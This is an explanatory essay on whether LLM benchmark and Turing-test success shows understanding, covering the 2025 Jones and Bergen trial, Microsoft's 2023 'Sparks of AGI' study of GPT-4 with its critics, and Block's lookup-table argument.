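# Inferring understanding from benchmark performance in large language models

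## From test scores to understanding

A large language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Its developers feed it an enormous body of writing, split into short units called tokens, and adjust the network's internal numbers until it is good at predicting the next token. Tokens are often pieces of words. For example, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Developers then usually train the network further to follow instructions and solve problems, because a bare text predictor makes a poor assistant.

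Large language models now score at or above expert level on many tests, including tests written for people. GPT-4 already ranked between the 80th and 99th percentile on graduate admissions exams such as the GRE and the LSAT. Some researchers conclude from results like these that the models understand what they read and write, or that they are generally intelligent. Others accept the scores but reject the conclusion. Researchers were divided even before GPT-4. A 2022 survey asked natural-language processing researchers whether a model that learned from text alone could, in principle, ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) report in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* that, of the 480 who answered, 51% said yes and 49% said no.

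Much of the evidence comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. For example, the General Language Understanding Evaluation includes tasks in which a system must decide whether one sentence follows from another. Mitchell and Krakauer point out that names like this one, or "reading comprehension" or "commonsense reasoning", imply that a system needs humanlike understanding to do well. TheLLM's score, however, only counts right answers to particular items under particular conditions.

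In a capability study, researchers give a model many tasks, often from unrelated fields, and draw conclusions about what it can do. The best known is Microsoft's 2023 study of GPT-4. "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" concludes that the model could reasonably be considered an early and incomplete artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with broad human-level cognitive ability. A developer who only wants to choose between two models can rely on the benchmark score, but researchers conducting a capability study have to infer competence, meaning the underlying ability, from performance, meaning what the model did on the tests.

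Most work of both kinds uses a black-box method, in which researchers study the model only through its inputs and outputs. The philosopher Alex Grzankowski places the Microsoft study in this tradition. Much of the dispute is about whether any black-box study could support the conclusion. Grzankowski thinks none could (*Real Sparks of Artificial Intelligence and the Importance of Inner Interpretability*, 2024).

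### The inference in premises

Put baldly, the reasoning runs like this:

1. The model succeeds on many varied tasks.
2. In people, success on such tasks comes from understanding, or from general intelligence.
3. So the model has understanding, or general intelligence, too.

As written, the argument's conclusion does not follow, because premise 2 is about people and nothing connects people to the model. The argument needs a further premise that whatever explains the success in people also explains it in the model.

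Grzankowski finds two tacit assumptions behind the Microsoft study's step from test scores to understanding. One is that a test good enough for children is good enough for language models. The other is that intelligent-looking behavior is enough to conclude that intelligence is present. A person could hold either without the other. For example, someone might accept that behavior is enough but think that a test for four-year-olds samples the wrong behavior in a model trained on a large part of the internet.

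Psychologists know from biology and brain research that a child's brain works in many of the same ways as an adult's, so they can reasonably assume the missing premise, that similar answers have similar causes. Anyone who draws the same inference about a language model has to argue for that premise.

### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who infer understanding from benchmark success disagree about how strongly success supports that conclusion, and an argument that refutes one version of the inference may not affect another. The strongest version is that nothing could succeed on the tasks without understanding them. A more moderate version is that success is strong evidence of understanding, which should make a reasonable person fairly confident but still open to correction. The most cautious version is that success is weak evidence, which should raise one's confidence a little. The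 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* makes similar distinctions for Turing's test (below), separating logically sufficient conditions from defeasible ones and from probabilistic support of varying strength.

A likelihood ratio makes the differences exact. It measures how much more probable the result is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false:

$$\text{likelihood ratio} = \frac{P(\text{success} \mid \text{understanding})}{P(\text{success} \mid \text{no understanding})}$$

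The likelihood ratio is the probability of these scores if the model understands, divided by their probability if it doesn't. The second probability is zero if success entails understanding, much smaller than the first if success is strong evidence, and close to the first if success is weak evidence. For illustration, suppose someone initially gives a 10% chance that a model understands, or odds of 1 to 9. Results with a likelihood ratio of 2 raise the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%, and results with a ratio of 100 raise them to 100 to 9, or about 92%. Most of the argument is therefore about how easily a system could get these scores without understanding.

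A critic can refute the entailment claim with one conceivable system that succeeds without understanding, even if nobody could build it, and philosophers have supplied several. Such a system barely weakens the claim of strong evidence, because a machine that nobody could build hardly changes the probability that an actual machine succeeded without understanding. This partly explains a tension that Shieber sets out to resolve in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*. Philosophers conventionally hold that passing Turing's test is hopeless as a sufficient condition for intelligence, yet denying intelligence to a machine that really passed a full version of the test would seem merely stubborn. A person can consistently hold both views by rejecting entailment and accepting strong evidence.

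Weak evidence can also add up, but only if the results are reasonably independent. If a model could pass fifty benchmarks with the same trick, passing all fifty is little better evidence of understanding than passing one.

### Turing's imitation game

The idea of judging a machine by its answers is much older than language models. The mathematician Alan Turing gave it its standard form, though his proposal is narrower and odder than its reputation. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, began with the question "Can machines think?" but almost immediately replaced it with a different one. He wrote that a proper treatment would start with definitions of "machine" and "think", but if common usage fixed those definitions, the question would have to be answered by something like a Gallup poll, which he found absurd.

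The new question concerns a game for three people. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to tell which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator, and the woman tries to help. Turing asks whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's part. Later in the paper, Turing has a man play the woman's part. In the version that researchers now treat as standard, the interrogator no longer has to tell a man from a woman. Instead, a machine and a person each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

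Turing restricted "machine" to digital computers but never defined thinking. In a 1952 BBC broadcast, which *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes, he said that if pressed he could offer little more than "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head", and that he saw no need to agree on a definition. He also didn't say how many rounds a machine must play. The figure that people usually quote from his 1950 paper comes from a forecast that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of identifying them correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this prediction from the test itself, since anyone can run Turing's test with a different percentage or time limit.

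Turing also meant the game to count in a machine's favour if it played well, but not to prove much if it played badly. He granted that a machine might play badly because it thought very differently from a person. He called this a strong objection, but said it need not trouble anybody if a machine did play well. Commentators disagree about how much he thought success would prove. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *The Turing Test* takes doing well to be sufficient for thinking, in the everyday sense of the word. The Stanford entry takes it to be probabilistic support, which grows with the length of the questioning, the skill of the people involved and the number of sessions. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, denies that the game was a test of intelligence and treats it as a description of how people come to judge something intelligent.

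Turing's comparison fits the evidential reading best. He likened the game, without the human rival, to a viva voce, an oral examination that tests whether a student really understands something or has "learnt it parrot fashion". Examiners rely on vivas and are sometimes wrong. Turing thought that a critic who demanded more than this would be unable to credit other people with thought, which we ordinarily do by "polite convention". A capability study is much closer to the viva than to the three-player game because it has probing questions and no human rival.

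### The 2025 trial

For decades no program came close to passing the three-player version of the Turing test. Even when the machine was an earlier language model, interrogators picked it out more than 90% of the time. In 2025 the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported a trial in which OpenAI's GPT-4.5 did better than the human players. The journal version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds an experiment.

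The participants were 126 psychology undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research studies. Each person played eight rounds, four as interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator chatted with a human and an AI system on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was the human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained, with a median length of eight messages.

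The comparison conditions make the trial informative. GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B were each tested with two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model that it was in a Turing test and should convince the interrogator that it was human, and gave some background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to act as a young, introverted person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The researchers chose the persona prompt and these two models because they had performed best in an exploratory study of five prompts and seven models. The baselines were GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with the minimal prompt, and ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

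How often interrogators chose the AI system over the real person:

| AI witness | Undergraduates | Prolific | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 69% | 76% | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona prompt | 45% | 65% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, minimal prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% |

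In 73% of paired conversations, the interrogator took GPT-4.5 for the human and the human for the machine, where guessing would give 50%. Interrogators therefore identified GPT-4.5 correctly 27% of the time; Turing had forecast that they would be right no more than 70% of the time. ELIZA's poor results rule out the explanation that interrogators weren't trying. Jones and Bergen then ran another 396 games, each fifteen minutes long, using GPT-5 because OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5. Interrogators chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time, LLaMa 56% and ELIZA 17%, so the result does not depend on the short time limit of the earlier games.

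This result is very strong evidence that language models can pass for people in short conversations, but much weaker evidence that they understand. The same GPT-4.5 was judged human in 36% of games, and in 73% when told to act like a shy young person who uses slang. It is unlikely that those instructions doubled its understanding of anything. The interrogators also rarely tested for understanding. They made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. Some judged ELIZA to be human because they thought an AI would not be so rude, and a witness's not knowing something was among the reasons associated with correct verdicts.

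Jones and Bergen answer the charge that the model wins by simple tricks. Each game sets the model against a real person, so it has to seem more human than its rival, not just plausible. That's fair, but the model was told to play an introverted 19-year-old, while its rival had no coaching. Jones and Bergen allow that people might have matched GPT-4.5 if given the same instructions. They prefer to read the test as a measure of humanlikeness, or more exactly of how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations of humans and of machines. Bergen says in UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans* that raw intelligence is no longer the real issue, given how many questions AI answers faster and more accurately than people do.

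### Why the answer matters

Nobody can test a model on every case it will meet. A hospital or school that relies on one assumes that good results on the tested cases will carry over to the rest, and how safe that assumption is depends on what produced the results. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a case where it failed. BERT, an early language model from Google, came close to human performance on a benchmark that presents a short argument and asks which of two statements is consistent with it. One research group then noticed that certain words in the statements, such as "not", helped to predict the right answer. When the group altered the dataset to remove these cues, BERT dropped to roughly random guessing. BERT was far smaller than current models, and its failure is little evidence of how often they rely on such cues. But anyone who had inferred from the original score that BERT understood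 arguments would have wrongly trusted it with new ones.

Rapaport thinks it matters less whether language models are really intelligent. People already take their output at face value, for instance when they accept the AI-written summary above a list of search results, without first settling whether the system is intelligent. This seems right about how people behave, but the difference between understanding a question and relying on a cue that happens to give the right answer still matters to whether their trust is well placed.

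The inference also appears, usually in compressed form, in announcements of AGI. In February 2026, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature* by four academics in San Diego (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026), answered yes. The philosophy news site Daily Nous, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, quotes the paper's conclusion that by reasonable standards generally intelligent artificial systems exist. The paper gives a worked-out argument, but many announcements list scores and then use the word "intelligence", leaving the reader to supply the second premise and the missing one. The scores may well be accurate, and they establish premise 1, but a reader still has to ask what else could have produced them and whether they are offered as proof or only as evidence.

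## The 2023 Microsoft study of GPT-4 and its first critics

In March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, a Microsoft Research team led by the machine learning theorist Sébastien Bubeck published "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". The paper is about 155 pages long, and much of it consists of prompts, the model's answers and the researchers' comments on them.

The researchers had been using an unreleased version of GPT-4 for months. This American Life's *Greetings, People Of Earth*, a radio documentary, traces the work to a demonstration at Microsoft's headquarters in September 2022. A limited number of employees then signed secrecy agreements to get access to the model, and a small group met every Friday to compare what they had seen. *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) attributes this early access to Microsoft's investment in OpenAI.

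Some of the researchers began as sceptics. Ronen Eldan, a mathematician, compared earlier language models to his wife, a psychologist who can bluff her way through a few minutes of conversation on any topic. When a mathematics professor they met in Tel Aviv described his research, she remarked that he was looking at the Johnson graph, a phrase she had picked up from Eldan. The remark was correct, and the professor took her for a mathematician. Eldan thought that language models were bluffing in the same way and that a long enough conversation would expose them. The team therefore knew from the start that it had to rule out bluffing as an explanation.

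### How the team tested GPT-4

The team took its definition of intelligence from a 1994 statement by a group of psychologists, who described it as a very general mental capability that includes reasoning, planning, solving problems, thinking abstractly, comprehending complex ideas, and learning quickly and from experience. Fanatical Futurist's *AI and intelligence* (2023) quotes the team's comment that intelligence is therefore not limited to one domain or task. The definition gives researchers a list of abilities to look for, but no way to measure them and no standard for how much of each is enough.

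Working from this list, the team tested GPT-4 on language, coding, mathematics, drawing, medicine, law, psychology, games and the use of software tools. Many prompts deliberately mixed fields, because the researchers regarded the ability to combine information from different domains as a key measure of intelligence. Metz (2023) describes several of these prompts in *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*. In one, the researchers asked for a rhyming proof that there are infinitely many prime numbers. In another, they asked for a letter from Mahatma Gandhi to his wife in support of an electron's campaign for US president.

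In a 2023 interview for Microsoft Research's podcast *AI Frontiers*, Bubeck explained why the team didn't rely on benchmarks. The researchers did not know what OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on, so they had to assume that any published test might have been in the training data. They had direct evidence for one benchmark, Google's BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Its files contain a hidden code that a model should be able to reproduce only if its training data included those files, and GPT-4 could reproduce it.

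Another problem was that tests written for people left out abilities that people are assumed to have. GPT-4 easily passed mock interviews for software engineering jobs, and on the Amazon one it outscored every human user of the practice website. Bubeck thought it misleading to conclude that Amazon could hire it. The interviews did not test whether a candidate could remember the previous day, and GPT-4 kept no memory between sessions. For many of the tasks that most interested the team, nobody could write an answer key. If a benchmark contains a human-written film review and the model writes a very different one, it is unclear whether the difference should count against the model.

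The researchers therefore wrote their own prompts and followed up on the answers in conversation. Bubeck pointed out that a search engine can answer many hard questions without anyone calling it intelligent. GPT-4 impressed him because it could explain an answer and discuss it.

With this approach, the results depended on the researchers, who chose what to ask and when to stop, and judged whether a reply was good. On a benchmark, by contrast, anyone can recount the right answers. Grzankowski quotes the paper's own description of the approach as "somewhat subjective and informal" and its admission that the work may not meet rigorous scientific standards.

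### Eggs, a unicorn and a mathematical conversation

In the study's best-known test, the team asked the models how to stack a laptop, a book, a bottle, a nail and nine eggs so that nothing would fall. The older ChatGPT suggested balancing the nail on the bottle and the eggs on the nail. GPT-4 put the book at the bottom and arranged the eggs on it in a three-by-three square to spread the weight. It then placed the laptop on the eggs, the bottle on the laptop, and the nail on the bottle cap, point up.

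Bubeck is sure that this answer was not online. If he is right, the answer is some evidence that the model used information about the shapes of the objects and what can support what. The strength of that evidence depends on how the model does with other objects. Melanie Mitchell, the AI researcher who co-wrote the review of the understanding debate, set GPT-4 a similar problem with a marshmallow, a toothpick, a glass of water and a bowl of pudding. Heaven (2023) reports in *Large language models aren’t people* that GPT-4 proposed sticking the toothpick in the pudding, putting the marshmallow on the toothpick and balancing the full glass of water on the marshmallow. Mitchell's result is also a single example, and she would have had only the public version of GPT-4, which Microsoft says was less powerful. Still, the two answers together look more like a patchy ability than a general grasp of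 how things balance.

For a second test, Bubeck asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for diagrams in scientific documents. The model had learned only from text, but its code produced a recognizable animal, with an oval body, rectangular legs and a small yellow triangle for a horn. His colleague Ece Kamar suspected that the model had memorized a drawing. To check, the team deleted the lines of code for the horn and turned the unicorn to face the other way. When they gave the altered code to a fresh session of GPT-4 and asked it to add the horn, the model put it on the head.

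The unicorn test comes much closer to a controlled experiment than the stacking question does. A model reproducing a memorized drawing would probably have put the horn back where it used to be. To place it correctly, GPT-4 had to work out from the code which shape was the head. Bubeck concluded that GPT-4 really understood what a unicorn is. The test supports this larger claim less well, since locating the head takes only a small part of what people know about unicorns.

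In the study's boldest comment, the team wrote that a long conversation about mathematics showed GPT-4's "profound understanding" of undergraduate-level concepts and considerable creativity. GPT-4 mistakenly wrote $2^{n-1}$ instead of $2^{n/2}$ during the conversation, but the team thought the rest of the exchange showed that the error did not come from a lack of understanding.

For $n = 20$, the first expression is 524,288 and the second is only 1,024. But people who understand a subject also write down wrong exponents, and the team kept asking questions to see whether the mistake went deeper, as a good examiner would. However, the team does not seem to have decided beforehand what would count as a deeper mistake. If right answers count as signs of understanding, and wrong ones count as slips whenever the model recovers later in the conversation, it's hard to see how an ordinary conversation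 could have counted as evidence against the model's understanding.

Another proof in the study shows how much a judgement can depend on the reader's generosity. GPT-4 is working with a function $g$ and a number $y^*$ for which $g(x) + g(y^*) \le 2xy^*$. Having supposed that $g(x) > x^2$, it asserts that $g(y^*)$ must be less than $(y^*)^2$, since otherwise the sum would be too large. This is true, but only because of a step that GPT-4 left out. If $g(y^*)$ were at least $(y^*)^2$, then

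$$g(x) + g(y^*) > x^2 + (y^*)^2 \ge 2xy^*$$

where the last inequality holds because $(x - y^*)^2$ is never negative. The team called the proof correct. A mathematician would happily accept the same gap from a colleague, who could almost certainly fill it on request. A reader who doesn't already assume that of GPT-4 has less reason to be generous, and the written proof doesn't settle the matter.

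Some prompts were less novel than others. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, tried a version of a puzzle that psychologists use to test whether children can track other people's beliefs. John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and while he is away Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-4 answered correctly that John would still think the cat was in the basket. It added that the cat thinks it is in the box, and that the box and basket think nothing because they are not sentient. These additions are unlikely to be copied, but the puzzle has appeared in print in many versions, so the correct answer is weaker evidence than the horn. Lee found the exchange delightful and disturbing, but he told This American Life that he was still not willing to say the model truly understands.

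### What the team concluded

In a summary of the findings that Grzankowski cites, the team credited GPT-4 with four markers of intelligence and reasonable performance on a fifth. The table lists each ability in the 1994 definition with what the paper and Bubeck's interview report about it.

| Ability | Where the team looked | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | Coding and mathematics | Present |
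| Abstract thought | Coding and mathematics | Present |
| Solving problems | New tasks in many fields, games, tools | Present |
| Comprehending complex ideas | Summaries, translation, prompts that combine fields | Present |
| Learning quickly and from experience | Games and unfamiliar tools | Partial: within a session only |
| Planning | Arithmetic, number puzzles, poems with constraints | The main weakness |

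The Microsoft team inferred abilities from examples, as its claim about reasoning shows. The team wrote that GPT-4's skills "clearly demonstrate" that the model can manipulate complex concepts, which the team calls a core aspect of reasoning (quoted in The Register, 2023). The examples do show GPT-4 producing correct work about complex concepts. But the claim that it manipulates those concepts is about how it produced the work, and the team had no direct evidence about that.

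The paper devotes a section to planning. Bubeck's favourite example gives the model a sum such as $3 \times 7 + 21 \times 27$ and asks which digit to change so that the result changes in a specified way. A person would try several digits before answering. GPT-4 tended to name one immediately and, when it was wrong, made further mistakes in justifying it. The team attributed this to the model producing text one token at a time, without being able to go back and revise.

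Some evidence supports this. When the team asked GPT-4 to write out the intermediate steps of calculations like $116 \times 114 + 178 \times 157$, its accuracy rose to 100% for numbers up to 40 and 90% for numbers up to 200. The improvement also suggests that "lack of planning" may not be quite the right name for the problem, because GPT-4 could carry out the steps, but only if it wrote them down.

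The team also reported that GPT-4 made things up. When asked for the McDonald's at Seattle's airport, for example, it gave gate C2 instead of B3. It could use a software tool that someone had just described to it, but it did not retain the description in the next session. When the team invented functions that worked in reverse, and named them to make this clear, GPT-4 called them as if they were the ordinary versions. Its behavior in that last case seems to me too closely matched to familiar code to count as flexible learning.

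Bubeck also said that GPT-4 could not discover new things. He thought proving theorems beyond the reach of human mathematicians would be an unambiguous demonstration, and he imagined a later model proving the Riemann hypothesis.

These limits qualify the conclusion that GPT-4 could reasonably count as an early and incomplete AGI. In the Microsoft Research interview, Bubeck accepted a distinction between "lowercase" and "uppercase" AGI. In his view, GPT-4 had the lowercase kind because it could take up almost any topic, reason about it, use tools and interact with people. He would have granted it the uppercase kind if it had also had memory and the ability to learn lasting new concepts. He did not think general intelligence requires competence in every possible environment, since people don't have that either.

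### The first criticisms

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime sceptic of claims about language models, replied almost at once, calling the paper a press release posing as science. His most serious complaint was that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about how it built GPT-4 or what text it used. He argued that outsiders could not test the claim of general intelligence because they could not tell which answers the model might have found in its training data. He adds in *GPT-4’s successes, and GPT-4’s failures* that the same secrecy prevents anyone from explaining why the model succeeds or predicting where it will fail.

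Contamination, the presence of test items in the training data, was a concern with GPT-4. According to Heaven, the engineer Horace He gave the model ten coding problems posted before 2021 and ten posted after. It solved all of the earlier problems and none of the later ones.

The Microsoft team could fairly reply that it had designed the study around this problem and had rejected benchmarks because of it. Copying is also a poor explanation of the horn on the reversed unicorn. But a new prompt can still resemble things the model has seen, and the closer the resemblance, the weaker a success is as evidence. Bubeck was confident that nobody had put a TikZ unicorn online. However, OpenAI also trained GPT-4 on data licensed from other companies, which a web search might not find, and Bubeck acknowledged that his team didn't know exactly what was in the training set. Marcus is therefore right about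 the limits of the evidence, though not in suggesting that everything had to be taken on faith.

Marcus also thought the conclusion was too vague to be useful. If GPT-4 is an early and incomplete AGI, he asked, why not a calculator, or Siri, or ELIZA? Bubeck's account of lowercase AGI rules out the calculator, which can't discuss a poem or draw a unicorn. But the team never said how badly GPT-4 would have had to do, or on which abilities, for the description to be unreasonable. Their definition of intelligence includes planning, yet GPT-4's failure at planning did not change their conclusion. Because the definition lists only what intelligence "involves", a supporter and a critic can agree on every result in the paper and still disagree about the conclusion.

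Other critics objected to how the team chose and presented its examples. Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told Metz that big companies were using the format of a research paper for public relations, and he pointed to the team's own admission that its approach was informal. Wired's *Some Glimpse AGI in ChatGPT. Others Call It a Mirage* (2023) reports that Talia Ringer of the University of Illinois found "some interesting phenomena" in the paper, followed by over-the-top claims.

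A small calculation shows why selection matters. Suppose a model can do a certain kind of task one time in ten. A researcher who tries ten such tasks has about a 65% chance of seeing at least one success:

$$1 - 0.9^{10} \approx 0.65$$

A reader who sees only that success can't tell whether the model gets the task right every time. The reader also needs to know how many prompts the team tried, how often it repeated each one, and how it chose the examples to print.

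In its defence, the team printed failures as well as successes and often compared GPT-4 with ChatGPT on the same prompt. A single striking success can also be informative. I would not expect a model with no relevant ability to draw a recognisable unicorn by guessing even once in a hundred attempts. So the examples can show that GPT-4 sometimes succeeds at a task. But the team also claimed that its performance was strikingly close to human level across all these fields. Hand-picked examples are poor evidence for that claim, because it is about how often GPT-4 succeeds.

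Lucy Cheke, a psychologist at the University of Cambridge, thinks it is reasonable to test how well a system does at a particular task, but not to use the result to make claims about general abilities. She was talking about AI evaluation in general, in an August 2023 article by Heaven in MIT Technology Review, and Heaven brought in the Microsoft study as an example.

The team's answer to this was that it used many tasks from unrelated fields. Psychologists also infer general ability from particular tasks, but they can do so because people who score well on one test tend to do well on similar ones. Heaven notes that with language models, a small change to a test can turn a top grade into a failing one. Bubeck said that GPT-4 could solve Olympiad-level mathematical problems and still make elementary mistakes in adding two numbers. If a person could solve such problems, that would be excellent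 evidence that they wouldn't make such mistakes. Because the same inference fails for GPT-4, adding more fields helps less than it seems to, and the team would have needed to show that success on one task predicted success on similar tasks.

Critics also pointed to Microsoft's financial interest. The company had invested $13 billion in OpenAI and was already building GPT-4 into its products. Bubeck and Lee told Metz that they had been unsure how to describe the model's behaviour and chose the title because they thought it would capture other researchers' imagination.

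None of this shows that any result is wrong. The financial interest didn't make everyone enthusiastic, and before the first demonstration Lee had worried that Microsoft was spending too much on this kind of technology. But such an interest matters more in this kind of study than in a benchmark comparison, because the findings depended so much on the researchers' own choices and judgements. The usual remedy is for people with no stake in the outcome to repeat the work.

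### Why outsiders could not repeat the study

Microsoft's team tested an early version of GPT-4 while OpenAI was still developing it. Before releasing the model, OpenAI trained it further to avoid hate speech, misinformation and other unwanted output. Outside experts therefore could not verify the paper's claims, even in 2023, according to Deccan Herald's *Microsoft says new AI shows signs of human reasoning*, another printing of Metz's story. The article also reports Microsoft's statement that the public version was less powerful.

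This difference made the study hard for outsiders to refute or confirm. If someone gave the public GPT-4 one of the published prompts and got a bad answer, the team could say that the earlier version had been better. A good answer would not have proved much about the earlier version either. The published prompts also soon lost their main advantage, their novelty, because anyone training a later model on text from the internet could pick them up along with the answers and commentary. Marcus passed on a related concern from the computer scientist Ernest Davis that OpenAI had begun to add users' experiments to its training data, so a prompt might stop being new as soon as someone had tried it.

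The public version of GPT-4 is no longer available either. OpenAI replaced GPT-4 in ChatGPT in 2025 but kept it available through its programming interface, which outside developers and researchers use to send prompts to a model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records that the company shut down the March 2023 version there on 26 March 2026 and scheduled the remaining GPT-4 for shutdown on 23 October. The October shutdown went ahead. Researchers can still put the study's questions to current models, but they would learn about those models, not GPT-4. OpenAI says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity for a model after its shutdown. Such an arrangement for GPT-4 would still only give researchers a released version, whereas Microsoft's team tested one that OpenAI never released.

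## Same answers from a different process

An older objection is that a system might produce any number of answers that look good by a process that involves no thought. This objection would still apply if outsiders had been able to repeat the Microsoft study and collect more of GPT-4's answers. The philosopher Ned Block gave the best-known version in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), using an imaginary machine that philosophers now call Blockhead.

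### Block's lookup machine

Block's target is the view that intelligence is just the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone says. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else, so the argument bears on understanding too. It runs as follows:

1. A machine that looks up every reply in a stored table could reply sensibly throughout a conversation of any fixed length.
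2. That machine would not be intelligent.
3. So the capacity to reply sensibly isn't enough for intelligence, and whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

The first premise relies on a person being able to type only so much in an hour, which makes the number of possible hour-long typed conversations finite, though enormous. Block imagines a team of programmers who list every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps writing that party's lines as his Aunt Bertha would. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next sentence in it. When the interrogator answers, the machine looks for conversations that begin with all three sentences so far, and so on. A longer test would defeat this list, though Block adds that no human could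 pass a test lasting five hundred years either. The programmers could prepare a list for any length fixed in advance.

Block defends the second premise, that the machine has "the intelligence of a toaster", partly by crediting its replies to its programmers. If it makes a clever pun, one of them thought of that pun beforehand. But a machine programmed with general methods for learning and solving problems could work out replies that its programmers never considered, and Block would credit those to the machine.

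Block also describes a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Once we know his method, his games are no evidence of talent. In a footnote, though, Block says the real problem with the machine is that it only matches strings, not that it copies. It would be just as unintelligent if its table had come together by a cosmic accident, with no programmers involved.

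None of this requires an intelligent system to work the way people do. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, write for our journals and turn out to have a very different psychology. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason. His conclusion excludes only processes that are too simple, and he admits that he can't say exactly how much "richness" is enough. So showing that a language model works differently from a person isn't enough to show that it lacks understanding.

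The computer scientist Drew McDermott disputes the second premise in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test* (2013). He imagines that cognitive scientists one day write a program that models a human mind. A computer could then apply automatic rules, of the kind that make software faster without changing what it does, until the program became a giant table. Nobody would have to think up the replies. McDermott argues that anyone who grants mental states to the first program should grant them to the optimized one.

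This makes the second premise less secure than the toaster remark suggests. But a defender of Block can reply that any thinking took place while the computer was filling in the table. Similarly, someone who looks up a product in a printed multiplication table isn't multiplying, even if the person who compiled the table was.

*Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, argues instead that the machine's linguistic behavior, not its inner process, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to reconcile with the thought experiment, in which Block stipulates that every reply is one a sensible person might give.

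### The size of the table

Nobody could build the table. Suppose that a language model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and that a conversation lasts 1,000 tokens, or roughly 750 English words. The number of possible sequences is

$$50{,}000^{1{,}000} = 10^{1{,}000 \times \log_{10} 50{,}000} \approx 10^{4{,}699}$$

The observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms. If each atom stored one entry, the table could hold every sequence of 17 tokens, or about a dozen words.

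Most of those sequences are gibberish, so the calculation overstates what a clever programmer would need. Block's own estimate counts only meaningful sentences. He supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that there are $10^{15}$ of them that are 20 words long, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of these, which gives $10^{1500}$ conversations. He also describes a smaller machine that stores a single reply to each thing the interrogator might say, in a branching tree. If the interrogator contributes half of the 1,000 tokens, the tree still needs about $10^{2{,}349}$ branches to cover every input.

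McDermott shows that a lookup table could not cover even one turn of conversation. He lets the interrogator type up to 500 characters, using mostly the 10,000 most common words, with a few invented words and some punctuation. That allows around $10^{367}$ different opening remarks. The observable universe has a volume of only about $2 \times 10^{185}$ cubic Planck lengths, and a Planck length is far smaller than any particle.

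Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is. This seems right. Unless McDermott's objection succeeds, Block's argument refutes the strongest version of the inference from benchmark scores, according to which nothing could score well without understanding.

### Whether an impossible machine weakens the evidence

The lookup table doesn't undermine the versions of the inference that treat success as evidence of understanding, because a machine that cannot exist doesn't make success without understanding any more probable. McDermott reports that the philosophers Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot make a similar point. They think the table would be a problem for Turing only if he had meant his test to define thought, since the test could still be reliable in the actual world.

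However, the table is impossible only for open-ended conversation. A benchmark with 10,000 fixed questions needs a table with 10,000 entries, which would fit easily on a phone. If the questions and answers are in the training data, a model could score well on them much as Blockhead does.

Millière and Buckner propose this possibility as a null hypothesis, which researchers should try to refute before accepting a more interesting explanation. They cite experiments in which neural networks learned labels that researchers had randomly assigned to millions of items. Since no principle connected the items to their labels, the networks could only have memorized the labels. Millière and Buckner still conclude that language models are more than Blockheads, because the models can also blend patterns from their training data into new text.

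The sizes of actual models support them. Meta trained the largest version of Llama 2, a 2023 model with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), on 2 trillion tokens. That is about 29 tokens per parameter, so the model had far too little room to store its training text word for word. It had to compress the text by exploiting regularities in it.

Broad success on new problems by a system of known size is evidence that it isn't using a table of stored answers. For example, there are about 810 billion ordered pairs of six-digit numbers, more than ten times the number of parameters in Llama 2. A model of that size couldn't have a separate entry for each sum, so it would need something like a procedure for adding to get every sum right.

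The size argument is weaker evidence for understanding. A pocket calculator also has a compact procedure for adding, and hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers. Compact rules can be shallow too. As Mitchell and Krakauer described, BERT relied on words like "not" to pick the right answer, which reduced a whole benchmark to a few cues. The size argument rules out the most extreme alternative to understanding but not the more realistic ones, which researchers have to exclude by choosing tasks where shallow rules would fail.

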